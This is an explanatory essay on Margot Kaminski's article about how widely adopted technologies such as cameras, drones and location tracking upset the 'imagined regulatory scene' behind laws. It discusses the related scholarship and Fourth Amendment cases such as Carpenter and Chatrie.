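# Margot Kaminski's "Technological 'Disruption' of the Law's Imagined Scene"

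## The essay and the debate it joins

Margot Kaminski's *Technological “Disruption” of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2021) is an essay on how new technology affects existing law. Kaminski argues that people who make or interpret a law have a typical setting in mind, and that a technology can change the forces at work in that setting once enough people use it. The law may then stop serving its purpose even though its text has not changed.

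Kaminski teaches law at the University of Colorado. When the essay came out, she was an associate professor there and directed the privacy initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the university's centre for law, technology and entrepreneurship. Her later papers deal with AI law and the regulation of risk, but the essay's own examples are mostly cameras, drones, file sharing and online platforms. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published it in volume 36, number 3, starting at page 883. Lawyers cite it as 2021, the year of the volume, but the final proof is stamped July 2022 and the journal posted the file in January 2023. The proof predates ChatGPT by four months, so the essay is not a source for her views on chatbots.

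The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT) and the journal held their 25th annual symposium, on April 15 and 16, 2021, as a tribute to the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg and his article "Lex Informatica", according to BCLT's overview of its work, *Data Science and Information Technology*. The journal issue with Kaminski's essay also drew on a second symposium, about race and technology law, as Katyal (2022) explains in the foreword, *Lex Reformatica*. Kaminski's subtitle, "Some Lessons from Lex Informatica", shows that she was writing for the Reidenberg symposium.

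### The law of the horse

Kaminski starts from an old insult to her field. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, told an early conference on internet law that the subject did not exist. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, summarized his message to the internet lawyers there as "Go home." A former dean of Easterbrook's law school had been proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse", and Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, explained why. Many cases deal with horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but a student who reads every case about kicks will not learn the law of torts (the law of civil wrongs) very well. She should instead study torts, property and contracts, which also cover the cases about horses.

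Easterbrook also argued in the speech that lawyers know little about computers and predict their future badly, so any law they tailor to the technology will soon stop fitting it. Courts had not even settled how far researchers may photocopy journal articles. He advised getting intellectual property law right in general and then applying it to networks. He granted that networks make copying cheaper and that cheap copying tempts people to break the law, which might call for more prosecutors. But "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." Kaminski's essay conflicts with that sentence more than with any other in the speech, because many of the changes she describes are drops in cost, and she thinks such a drop can reopen the question of what the law should be.

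Kaminski writes of Easterbrook, "He was wrong." She supports this with Reidenberg's *Lex Informatica* (1997), which she dates to 1998 (the law review's volume spans both years). Reidenberg adapted his title from *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed as they traded across borders, independently of local rulers. He argued that users of computer networks are also subject to rules that no government made, because technical capabilities and design choices determine what people can do with information.

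In his example, a printed magazine keeps no record of which pages a reader looked at, but browser makers configured their product to record where a user goes on the web. Collection of personal data became the default without a vote by any legislature, and users could avoid it only if the designers had built in a way to do so. Kaminski stresses that technologists usually make such choices and that the software then applies them automatically, with no court involved.

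Other writers of the time described the internet as a frontier beyond the reach of law. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand the rules in the technology and use them. Governments could, for example, influence technical standards or encourage privacy tools such as cryptography. Kaminski sees this as a forerunner of "privacy by design", the policy of building privacy protection into a system from the start, which the European Union later wrote into its data protection law. She also notes that rules in software can go wrong, as when copyright filters block lawful quotation. Lawrence Lessig's book *Code* (1999) made the general idea famous by treating architecture, meaning the design of a physical or digital setting, as a force that regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg as the most important precursor of Lessig's formulation.

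This answers Easterbrook's charge that the field has no unifying principle, because one can ask of a browser, a content filter or a car what rule its design imposes, who chose that rule and whether the law can reach it. It does not answer his other complaint, that lawyers are bad at predicting technology. Easterbrook and Reidenberg were also closer than the story of the horse suggests. Easterbrook himself proposed building a rule into a design, through a technical convention under which every file would carry its own terms for copying, programs would read the terms, and payment would follow automatically. He wanted standards bodies and private bargains to produce the convention, while Reidenberg gave public authorities a larger role.

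### Does technology disrupt the law?

By the 2010s, scholars in the field no longer had to justify its existence and instead argued about what makes a technology a special problem for law. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) wrote that robotics has "a different set of essential qualities than the Internet": embodiment (a program can now cause physical injury), emergence (nobody can fully predict what the machine will do) and social valence (people tend to treat a moving, responsive object as if it were alive). He expected these qualities to set off a legal debate of their own.

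Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, admired the account but rejected its central term, "essential qualities." He argued that people keep finding new uses for a technology, so a list of such qualities describes only how people use it at the time. Thirty years earlier, someone might have said that the essence of a cell phone was making calls away from home, which is no longer its main use. In 1991 the internet seemed essentially anonymous and unconstrained by borders, but by 1999 it was clearer that states could control much of its traffic.

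Balkin's better argument is that lawyers find physical injury by robots so striking partly because of earlier law. Judges had limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services immunity for much of the harm that their users cause. Had that law been different, the same machine would have posed a different problem. Balkin does not deny that robots injure people or behave unpredictably. He disagrees with Calo only about where the legal importance of these facts comes from. He traces it to the meeting between a new technology and existing expectations, which he calls the "scene of regulation". The phrase goes back to his earlier work with Reva Siegel, and Kaminski later built her essay on it.

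Kaminski quotes two further positions in a long footnote. Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), rejected the premise that technology drives law. She tested the theory that some technologies are exceptional and found that none were. She wanted scholars to study how technologies and practices take shape within particular legal contexts. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), objected to studying technologies one at a time. They argued that whatever one scholar concludes about whether drones are exceptional, the next starts over with driverless cars and doesn't notice that many of the questions are the same. They therefore looked for the kinds of legal uncertainty that recur across technologies.

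Kaminski thanks Calo, Jones and Crootof for their comments, and her position draws on several sides of the debate. She agrees with Jones that technology does not drive the law. She puts "disruption" in quotation marks because the word suggests an outside force acting on passive law, and she warns that when lawyers say "technology" they nearly always mean people's adoption and use of it. But she keeps the word "disruption" because she thinks large-scale changes in people's habits do affect law.

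Calo has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix 2025), an interview about his 2025 book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, he calls technology a social fact like any other. He says he is no exceptionalist, though he thinks technology feels exceptionally inevitable. One of his stories would fit Balkin's argument. Nevada wrote a pioneering law on driverless cars with the car Google had shown its legislators in mind. The law covered any case in which a computer does what a driver would do. Makers of luxury cars then pointed out that this included adaptive cruise control and self-parking, and within a year the state had to repeal the law and start again.

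Yet the old question remains part of the method Calo recommends. An analyst should first define the technology and separate its essential features from its contingent ones, then work out its effects on people and institutions, then examine the law against a stated idea of what would be good, and only then propose a remedy. Calo told Hendrix that much of the work since Lessig aims to restore how things were before a technology arrived. He considers that one possible goal and thinks a scholar has to choose it openly.

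### How law gives a technology its meaning

Jones's alternative, the legal construction of technology, is the view that the law gives a technology its legal meaning and so helps determine whether it looks disruptive. Courts also construct the legal meaning of ordinary things. Kaminski's favourite example is a 1999 Michigan appeals court ruling that dust is generally "intangible" for the purposes of trespass. The judges knew that one can touch dust, but they were deciding which kind of lawsuit its victims could bring.

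Kaminski had applied the same idea to AI four years before the essay. *Authorship, Disrupted* (Kaminski, 2017) compared how American copyright law and First Amendment free speech law frame an algorithm that writes. She argued that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only because the law's structure makes that feature relevant.

If a program composes a poem and no person chooses the words, the poem raises different problems in copyright and First Amendment law. Copyright gives exclusive rights in works of authorship, so the lack of a human author raises the question whether anyone can own the poem. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speech, and American courts have long considered the interests of readers and listeners as well as those of speakers. A reader may have a claim to read the poem whoever or whatever wrote it, so the missing author is less of an obstacle,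 and the argument shifts to the reasons for protecting speech. The program and the poem are the same in both cases, so the program's essential qualities could not explain why the two problems differ.

Kaminski derived a scale of disruption from this. A new technology sometimes requires a small adjustment to doctrine, sometimes falls between two legal categories, and sometimes forces lawyers to return to the theory behind a rule.

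### The kind of disruption that Kaminski isolates

The 2021 essay covers one item in a larger inventory of the ways technology disrupts law, which Kaminski expects will take decades to complete. Some of the other items are institutional, as when a new technology falls into a gap between two agencies or under several at once. The best-known item is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology, so that, in Reidenberg's words, "today's regulations may easily pertain to yesterday's technologies." Lawmakers can respond by writing rules that name no particular technology, setting up expert agencies, letting firms try out products under supervision, or leaving details to technical standards that experts revise more often than a legislature could.

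Another familiar problem is classification. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a stroller or, today, a drone is a harder case. Hart thought that the words of a rule have a core of settled meaning that judges can simply apply. In a famous reply, Lon Fuller argued that judges must always consider the rule's purpose as well. Kaminski accepts that much of this is ordinary legal work, in which lawyers sort new facts into old categories. Occasionally the sorting fails, and they have to ask why the rule exists.

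Kaminski focuses on what happens "not on the page but in our heads", in the picture of the world that lawmakers and judges hold before they argue about wording or choose a regulator. She sees this as another example of legal construction, and says that many scholars already reason from changes in this picture, though few have recognised that reasoning as a distinct kind of argument.

Hart's park can show the difference, although Kaminski does not use it this way. Suppose that the ban on vehicles kept the park quiet because, in practice, only vehicles made much noise there. The drafters relied on that fact but never wrote it down. Then people begin to fly drones over the lawns. Even if a court rules within a week that a drone is not a vehicle, the quiet will be gone. A town council that met the same afternoon would still have to decide whether to restore the quiet for visitors, and who should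 bear the burden of doing so.

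## What an imagined regulatory scene is and how technology changes it

The phrase "imagined regulatory scene" comes from *Principles, Practices, and Social Movements*, a 2006 essay on American constitutional law by the Yale professors Balkin and Siegel. They define a principle as a norm of conduct that expresses a value. One example is the rule that government should not treat speech differently because of its content. The rule sounds as if it applied everywhere, but a judge can't tell from the wording alone which cases it covers. Balkin and Siegel argue that people understand the rule because they have in mind the typical problems it should solve and the typical practices it allows or forbids. They call this set of problems and practices the regulatory scene.

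The scene behind the rule against classifying people by race is Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the United States, and above all the segregated schools that the Supreme Court condemned in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). The scene behind the rule against content discrimination is the prosecution of dissenters, such as Communist sympathisers or anti-war protesters. These scenes show why the rules make sense, and the rules in turn help explain the scenes. The rule against racial classification, for example, explains what was wrong with the segregated school.

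A principle comes "unstuck", in their word, when something disturbs this background. People may then be unsure which cases the principle covers. Suppose a witness describes the criminal as a young African American man with a scar on his right hand. The example of Jim Crow doesn't make clear whether the government classifies people by race when the police look for a man of that description. People may also doubt the reason for the principle. They usually defend the ban on racial classification as a way to prevent discrimination. But affirmative action classifies people by race to help disadvantaged groups, so they may doubt that the ban always serves that purpose.

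### What technology did to copyright

New technology can disturb a principle's background, but Balkin and Siegel say that it rarely does so alone. Their main example is copyright. Copyright stops people from publishing certain words, so in the abstract it has always been in tension with free speech. Few people worried about this until the Supreme Court extended free speech protection to areas such as defamation. Around 1970, the scholars Paul Goldstein and Melville Nimmer tried to explain how copyright could survive that expansion. Nimmer argued that Congress may regulate copyrighted expression as long as the law keeps certain safeguards, including limited terms and fair use. The two scholars' solutions lasted about twenty years.

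The commercial internet reopened the question in the early 1990s. Media companies saw easy copying as a threat to their property, while programmers, librarians, artists and others saw a chance to cut copyright back. The companies had better lobbyists, and a government white paper took up their concerns in 1995. In 1998 Congress lengthened copyright terms and passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works. It was only as the companies won these victories that growing numbers of citizens began to argue that free speech limits copyright in the new media. In 2003, in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court upheld the longer terms, reasoning that copyright law has built-in protections for speech.

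Cheap copying could have weakened copyright as easily as strengthened it. The outcome depended on lobbying, legislation and a lawsuit, and Balkin and Siegel expected the fight to continue after *Eldred*.

Their other long example involves no new technology. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American civil rights groups distrusted official records of people's race, and the Supreme Court struck down a law that put candidates' race on the ballot. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then changed the purpose of collecting racial data by making the data part of how equality was enforced, and the groups came to support its collection. This fits the view of Jones, a participant in the earlier debate, that technology is not exceptional.

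The law review published two replies. *Principles in Practice* described the essay as an elegant bridge between the study of legal doctrine and the study of activism, "but not without flaws", and its subtitle, "'Unstuck' or Sticky?", suggests that principles may be hard to separate from their usual settings. Ruger, in *Social Movements Everywhere* (2006), agreed with most of the essay but asked how a movement's idea turns into law. He thought Supreme Court justices more likely to adopt a new idea once it appears in state statutes, lower court decisions or even company policies. He also asked how scholars should explain constitutional change that no social movement drives. That question is awkward for Balkin and Siegel, who give movements the leading role, and it matters for Kaminski, who mentions no social movement in either of her main examples.

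### How Kaminski changes the idea

Balkin and Siegel examine what happens when people apply a principle in an entirely new setting, while Kaminski examines what happens when the setting stays and the balance of forces in it shifts. In the copyright case, lawyers extended free speech doctrine from the prosecution of dissenters to the length of copyright terms, where almost everything was different. In Kaminski's drone case, the homeowner, garden, fence and photographer are all still there, but the fence no longer blocks the view. She says this kind of shift differs from theirs "in degree, and perhaps in kind."

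Kaminski also applies the idea more widely than Balkin and Siegel, who wrote about constitutional principles. She thinks that every law and every policy discussion has an imagined setting behind it. For Balkin and Siegel, the setting mainly gives a principle its meaning. A segregated school, for example, shows what the ban on racial classification is about but does nothing to enforce it. In Kaminski's scenes, walls, costs and the fear of disgrace may also do some of what would otherwise require a law. Here she builds on Reidenberg's point that design is a source of rules.

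Several colleagues told Kaminski that her term resembled "sociotechnical imaginaries", a concept from science and technology studies. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim used the phrase for the shared ideas of social life and social order that a nation expresses in its scientific and technological projects. Their 2009 article applied it to nuclear regulation in the United States and South Korea.

Kaminski sees three differences between imagined regulatory scenes and sociotechnical imaginaries. Imaginaries often concern the future, whereas judges and regulators regularly build their scenes from current or past practice. A community or society creates an imaginary together, but a single judge can have a scene that may conflict with what most people around her imagine. Finally, lawyers use a scene to answer a specific question about law or regulation, and an imaginary need not have that use. The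 two can overlap. A nation's dream of cheap atomic power would be an imaginary, and it might also be a scene if legislators had it in mind when writing a law on licensing reactors.

If each judge can have her own scene, it is hard to know what any of them imagined. Kaminski reconstructs scenes from legal writing and from what people could do at the time, but she offers no method for checking the result. Angel's *Understanding the Techno-Legal Imaginaries of American Privacy Law Scholars* (2023) is an empirical study of a related subject, the futures that a legal community hopes to bring about by regulating technology. Angel read papers from the annual Privacy Law Scholars Conference between 2008 and 2022 and articles from 1992 to 2007 that those papers cite, and she interviewed a sample of the authors.

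Angel found that in the late 1990s these scholars wanted a free and pluralist society in which citizens controlled their own data. Most now want a society that is also equal and fair, and that holds companies to account. She thinks this change helps explain why they have moved from general principles of fair data handling towards rules about which uses of data the law should permit at all.

Angel discusses Kaminski's essay as related work, but she studies the future that scholars want, while Kaminski writes about the setting that lawyers take for granted, which people are less likely to write down. Angel also studied professors, not judges or legislators, and largely left out articles on government surveillance. Still, her draft suggests a way to test claims about what lawyers imagine, which is to read a lot of their writing over a long period and then ask them.

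### Constraint, affordance and mediation

Kaminski names three ways in which technology can change the architecture of a scene, and illustrates each with a website. A constraint makes an act harder or impossible, as when a site's design prevents a user from viewing certain profiles. An affordance lets people do something, including protect themselves, as when a site allows a user to rely on Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends sites a request not to track her activity. Mediation influences what people perceive, what they choose and who they become. For example, a shopping site may present its goods in a way that leads a user to buy something she would not otherwise have bought.

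A single technological change can remove a constraint on one person and give an affordance to another. Kaminski's example is the ease of distributing files online, which a copyright or privacy lawyer may see as removing an obstacle to infringement or to spreading private information, and a free speech lawyer as giving ordinary speakers an audience they never had. Kaminski thinks that much of Lessig's work dealt with how architecture prevents wrongdoing, and she credits Reidenberg with noticing what it enables as well. Affordances matter to the people the law is meant to protect, because a technology that makes wrongdoing no easier can still leave them worse off by taking away a tool they used to defend themselves.

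Mediation fits the picture of balanced forces less well. With a constraint or an affordance, an observer can ask whether it has become easier or harder for a person to get what she wants. If the technology also shapes what she wants, her wants are no longer a fixed basis for comparison. Kaminski accepts that technology can do this. She writes, "We become what they channel us into being," and warns that the "person" in her diagrams is not a static, separate actor. But she does not explain how a lawyer should then decide whether a change has upset the old balance or only produced people with different wishes. Her two worked examples do not raise the problem, since both concern what people can do to one another and how they can protect themselves.

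### The camera and the gossip press in 1890

In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, published *The Right to Privacy*, which Kaminski calls the founding document of American privacy law. They were concerned about "instantaneous photographs" and "newspaper enterprise".

Kaminski begins with the time before privacy torts, when people had no right to sue someone for exposing their private lives. In her account, they could manage without one because other forces limited such exposure. Anyone who wanted a picture of a person or an event had to draw it from memory, which took time, money and skill. Hardly anyone would pay for the result, because there were no gossip papers to buy and circulate it. Since gossips could not easily reach the general public, a community could control much of what they did by shaming or shunning them.

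Then easy-to-use cameras made it cheap to record how someone looked, and gossip papers bought scandalous pictures and sold them to a large public. (Kaminski notes that courts later had much the same discussion about audio recording, which was also cheaper and more reliable than what came before.) Communities could still shame a gossip, but this presumably worked better on a talkative neighbour than on a publisher who profited from strangers. The law still gave no right to sue. On Kaminski's reading, the goal also stayed the same, and Warren and Brandeis wanted new law to do what the cost of recording and social custom had done before.

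The example shows why Kaminski discusses sociotechnical change rather than the camera alone. The camera would have threatened far fewer people if photographers had only been able to paste their pictures into albums.

It also stretches the concept, because Balkin and Siegel's scene belongs to an existing legal principle, and there was no privacy tort before 1890. Kaminski writes that the earlier balance served a policy objective or a legal principle "without a need for law", so her idea also covers cases in which there is no rule because the surroundings make one unnecessary. This extension is useful because a lawyer may otherwise mistake the lack of a rule for a decision to allow the conduct. But it is hard to prove why a rule was missing. Lawmakers may have made no rule because shame and expense limited gossip enough, or because they thought the law should not deal with gossip. Kaminski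 cites no evidence on how well shame and expense protected people.

### The camera that flies

Kaminski had already used a version of her second example in talks and in a 2015 article, *Regulating Real World Surveillance*. The example starts in a world where cameras are everywhere and people have mostly adapted to them. Law provides some of their protection. A California statute, for example, restricts devices that capture what a photographer could otherwise have recorded only by trespassing.

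People also protect themselves in other ways. They can notice a camera by its shutter sound or flash, and a 2009 bill in Congress would have required phone cameras to make a sound. They can confront the photographer or put up a fence. They may also assume from experience that nobody can photograph them in certain places. Kaminski cites a 2016 BBC story about "newlyweds" on a rooftop whom a drone filmed by accident.

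A drone affects these protections unequally:

| Force in the scene | Ordinary camera | Drone with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Written law | Limits some recording | Same text |
| Warning | People can often see or hear the camera | Drones are still noisy and visible, "for now" |
| Social shaming | The photographer is usually close by | The operator is at a distance and often beyond reach |
| Fences and walls | Block the view from the ground | Still stand, but the camera looks over them |
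| Expected vantage point | Where a person can stand | The air above |
| Cost of an aerial picture | Flying lessons or a chartered helicopter | Low |

Much of the argument depends on the last row. Kaminski acknowledges that people in helicopters and planes could already see over fences, and that a photographer could already use a hidden camera to keep a distance from the people in the picture. But few people learn to fly or charter a helicopter to photograph a garden, so the expense protected gardens from aerial photography when fences could not. Cheap drones remove that protection and make pervasive surveillance from the air possible. She argues that this is different in kind from most earlier aerial photography "by being different in degree". Her argument depends on how many people end up flying camera drones near other people's homes, and she claims only that there is a "potential" for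 pervasive surveillance.

Kaminski is less exact about what the old balance protected. She concludes that drones upset "some equilibrium in service of some underlying principle" and does not name the principle. A homeowner would probably say it was privacy in the garden. But fences and the price of helicopters also kept people from photographing illegal dumping behind a factory wall, and a neighbour who wanted to expose the dumping would call the drone an affordance.

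## Whether a changed scene justifies changing the law

Scholars who find that a technology has changed a scene usually go on to say what the law should do about it. Kaminski does not set their reasoning out as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it in six steps:

1. Lawmakers or judges settled a rule in a scene that included forces other than law, such as cost, distance or shame.
2. The rule and those forces together struck a balance that served some principle.
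3. A technology came into wide use and changed one of the forces.
4. The rule, though unchanged, now serves the principle less well.
5. The old balance was worth keeping.
6. So the law, or the design of the technology, should restore it.

The rule that anyone may read a court file gives people less privacy when the files are online and searchable than the same rule did when they were on paper. A reader of paper files had to go to the courthouse and look through them. A reporter could check on a judge, but few strangers would ever read about someone's divorce. With online files, an employer can find the divorce in seconds. This doesn't prove that the old arrangement was better. A researcher who wants to compare thousands of sentences would say that paper files hid too much about the courts. She would also reject step 4, because she thinks the principle behind the rule is open justice, which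 the technology serves well.

Kaminski describes steps 1 to 4 and leaves steps 5 and 6 open. She writes that the reasoning "does not necessarily push in a particular normative or regulatory direction." Some scholars want new law to replace a lost obstacle. Others want to add "friction" to slow a technology down, or to build new protections into it. In debates about free speech, the question may be whether to welcome the change. Still, her vocabulary leans towards restoration, because a reader told that a technology "upsets" a balance and "undermines" a law's goals will assume that something good has been lost.

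### Relying on things that were hard to do

Harry Surden, a colleague of Kaminski's at Colorado, offers an argument for passing a new law when technology removes an old obstacle. As Kaminski describes it, his *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) separates obstacles that people build on purpose, such as fences and encryption, from "latent" ones that exist only because of the current state of technology. His examples are how hard it once was to sequence DNA, search paper court records and, before the photocopier, copy books. If society relies on a latent obstacle in place of a law, Surden argues, people may already have something like a right, which he calls a constraint-right. A legislature that protects them by statute is continuing an old right, which may be politically easier than creating a new one. Lawmakers remain free, in his view, to decide that the protection is not worth keeping.

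A lot depends on what it means for a law to "rely" on a practical limit. Officials who opened paper files to the public knew that few people would come to read them, and may well have counted on that. But nobody in 1940 had thought of genetic sequencing, so its expense can't be why the law left out genetic privacy. A law on genetic privacy may be a good idea, but it wouldn't continue a choice that anyone had made.

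Orin Kerr commits himself to step 5. He writes about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search for evidence. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) starts from "Year Zero", an imaginary time before anyone had tools for committing crimes or for catching criminals. New tools then help both criminals and the police. When a tool gives the police more power, judges strengthen Fourth Amendment protection to restore the earlier balance. As Kaminski reads him, Kerr claims both that judges do this and that they should.

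Laura Donohue also looks back to a time before digital surveillance, in *The Fourth Amendment in a Digital World* (2017), but reaches a different result. One of Kerr's rules for Year Zero is that the police are always free to watch suspects in public. Donohue points out that the police once lacked the means to follow many people for long, which protected people's privacy even on the street. She describes the past by what the police were able to do, while Kerr describes it by what they were allowed to do. Her description is closer to step 1, because the scene is supposed to include forces other than law.

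### Following a suspect, then and now

The Supreme Court reasoned much as Donohue does in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over records showing roughly where a robbery suspect's phone had been over seven days. Justice Elena Kagan retells the reasoning in her majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Before the digital age, following a suspect for long was "difficult and costly", so officers rarely did it, and people came to expect that nobody was recording their every move. Phone records removed that cost, and the Court held that obtaining them was a search, even though the suspect had made many of his journeys in public. This is nearly the whole six-step argument, with the cost of following someone as the lost force and the warrant as the way to make up for it.

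Kagan also gives a reason for step 5 by quoting a 2001 decision about heat sensors, in which the Court tried to preserve the "degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted." A judge who believes that a constitution fixed a certain level of protection has a legal duty to restore it, but a legislator considering drones or file sharing must give some other reason for preferring the past.

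*Chatrie* was a harder case because the tracking data covered only two hours. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to hand over data from its Location History service on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

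Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when two hours of being followed by an officer would not. This is a good question because the police have always had the resources to follow one person for two hours. Kagan's best answer is that officers used to have to choose whom to follow in advance, while Google's database let them go back after a crime and trace anyone who had been nearby. A request for two hours of data removes that obstacle as easily as a request for a week.

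But Kagan also bases the decision on the arguments that the Fourth Amendment protects private information in any quantity and that Google's users treat Location History as a personal journal. Neither argument depends on comparing old and new police work, so *Chatrie* follows the six steps only in part.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito imagined Chatrie taking road trips with advice from a travel agency, which in return had his permission to keep a detailed record of the trips and use it in its business. If a grand jury had demanded that record in the nineteenth century, Alito wrote, Chatrie could not have objected that this was a search. Gorsuch went back further, to the word "effects" in the Fourth Amendment, which he read as personal property. He compared Location History to a diary that its owner has left in someone else's care. Both justices appealed to early law, but Alito was thinking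 of a company's records and Gorsuch of a traveller's belongings, and they reached opposite conclusions.

By the time the Court ruled, Google had already restored an obstacle through a design change, as step 6 allows. In July 2025 it moved Location History data from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Such a restoration can be fragile, because a company can store the data on its servers again without asking a court or a legislature.

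### When people lose tools or change their minds

Surden and Kerr write about obstacles that hold someone back. Mary Anne Franks's *Unwilling Avatars* (2011) also considers what victims can do for themselves. Offline, a woman might identify and shame her harasser, and she could keep street harassment from affecting her at work. Online, the harasser may be anonymous, and her colleagues may see the abuse. Kaminski cites Franks's account as an example of lost affordances.

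Giving these victims back exactly what they lost would be hard. A real-name rule would help a woman identify her harasser, but it would also help him find her if she had been writing under a pseudonym. Women who put up with harassment on the street would hardly call the old scene balanced. But Franks doesn't have to show that it was, only that targets of online abuse have lost a defence they need.

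Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman have a stronger case for keeping an old balance, because courts had already protected it. Before the internet, courts recognised a privacy interest in "practically obscure" documents, which were open to the public but took an unrealistic amount of time and effort to find. In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), they argue that judges should recognise the same interest when people use a website's features to make information about themselves hard to find. In *Obscurity by Design*, they suggest that designers could help with features such as privacy settings, passwords and tools that keep pages out of search results.

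Step 6 is harder to apply to mediation, which can shape people's wishes. Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) describes a consumer who shops through technology that someone else designed. The seller records her behavior and uses the record to find and exploit the ways she is irrational. Calo writes that firms can thus "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born." A lawyer could still compare her with a shopper in an ordinary store and ask whether she buys things she would not have bought there.

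Julie Cohen's *What Privacy Is For* (2013) makes even that comparison doubtful. Cohen argues that nobody has a self that exists before culture, and that the tools people use gradually shape how they see the world. If so, other things had already shaped the shopper before the website did. Cohen fears that pervasive surveillance by powerful interests will leave citizens unable to "form and pursue meaningful agendas for human flourishing." A society could fail that test before a technology arrived as well as after, so her case for privacy rests on an idea of a good life and doesn't require showing that people once had one.

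### Objections to restoring the past

Kaminski briefly raises the main objections herself. One is that the reasoning is conservative. It can imply that the balance was perfect before the technology came, and a law that restores the past may stop people from developing new customs around the tool. But a defender only has to show that people were better protected before in some way that matters, as Hartzog and Stutzman can do with court decisions.

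The point about customs is harder to answer. People did get used to ordinary cameras, and a strict law in the 1890s might have prevented that. The best reply is that waiting also does harm, mostly to the people whom the technology exposes. Kaminski notes that the lack of a legal response can shift power or entrench inequalities.

Another objection is that people imagine different scenes, so an appeal to the past can support opposite rules. Kaminski's example is Kerr and Donohue, and the justices in *Chatrie* are a newer one. The most one can say in reply is that critics can challenge a scene once it is explicit. For instance, they can answer Alito's description of a travel agency by saying that no travel agency ever recorded a customer's position every two minutes. This won't settle the case, but it gives the two sides something definite to argue about.

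Opponents of a new rule may also appeal to technology neutrality, arguing that the law should not single out a new technology when it already tolerates one that does much the same thing. Alito made this argument about bank records, which the police can get from the bank without a warrant even though the records can show which political groups a person gives money to and whether she has seen a psychiatrist. Kagan answered, following *Carpenter*, that location data reveal far more and that phone users do not share them in any normal sense. Kaminski's point that cheap drones allow much more surveillance than helicopters answers the neutrality argument in a similar way.

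These replies depend on a difference of degree, and reasonable people will disagree about how large it must be. But neutrality is also incomplete, because it requires equal treatment without determining what that treatment should be. Gorsuch also compared location data with bank records, but he thought the rule on bank records was the mistake.

### Who should restore the balance

A person could accept that the old balance was worth keeping and still not want a new statute. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that general rules about injury, contract, property and crime are usually enough, and that judges should develop them case by case. He sees a cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that legislators can't know enough to predict where a technology is going, and that large companies tend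 to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Agencies then find the rules slow and difficult to update. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media companies check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state.

This is Easterbrook's position with a theory of politics added. It is most convincing against a detailed statute about a single product, which may be out of date within a few years. It is less convincing as a reason to think that general rules will keep working by themselves, because they also assumed a particular scene. Trespass law kept photographers out of gardens when they had to walk in to get a picture. A judge who applies it to a drone has to decide whether the rule was there to protect the land or the privacy of the family on it. A legislator would face the same choice about the old balance. Dickinson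 can reply that the judge will at least make that choice one case at a time, on real facts.

His solution also needs courts to keep deciding disputes and publishing their reasons. Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, published in the same journal issue as Kaminski's essay, gives reason to doubt that they will. She takes the term "control revolution" from the historian James Beniger, who studied how new information technology let businesses monitor and manage their work in much finer detail. Beniger and others found that this changed what companies produced, how they produced it and who benefited. Cohen argues that courts and agencies are organisations too, and have been changing in similar ways.

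Her first example is how disputes are handled. Networked systems have made it easier to send small consumer and workplace disputes to private processes outside the courts. In large cases, the parties manage settlements that judges supervise only in name. Managers, auditors and specialised arbitrators do much of the work, and the usual results are payments and compliance programmes. These processes typically don't produce opinions that later judges could cite, and the common law develops through such opinions.

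Cohen's argument also complicates step 4 of the six steps, in which the rule stays the same while the world around it changes. If a consumer's complaint now goes to a company's own online system, the rule may be the same on paper, but someone with different habits and incentives applies it. A lawmaker who wants to restore the old balance would have to consider the institution as well as the rule.

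### Finding out what lawmakers imagined

Step 1 is a historical claim, and it is hard to check because a legislature with hundreds of members may have had hundreds of scenes in mind. Kerr avoids this difficulty by admitting that Year Zero is a fiction, but he then has to justify his choice of fiction, which he can't do with historical evidence.

Old prices and technical manuals can show what people could and couldn't do when lawmakers made a rule, but not whether anyone relied on those limits. To find that out, a historian would look at hearings, early drafts and rejected bills. Suppose a committee dropped a privacy clause because its members thought nobody would ever search through the files. They would have been relying, in Surden's sense, on the difficulty of searching. But if they dropped the clause because they wanted the public to read the files, easier searching would serve their purpose.

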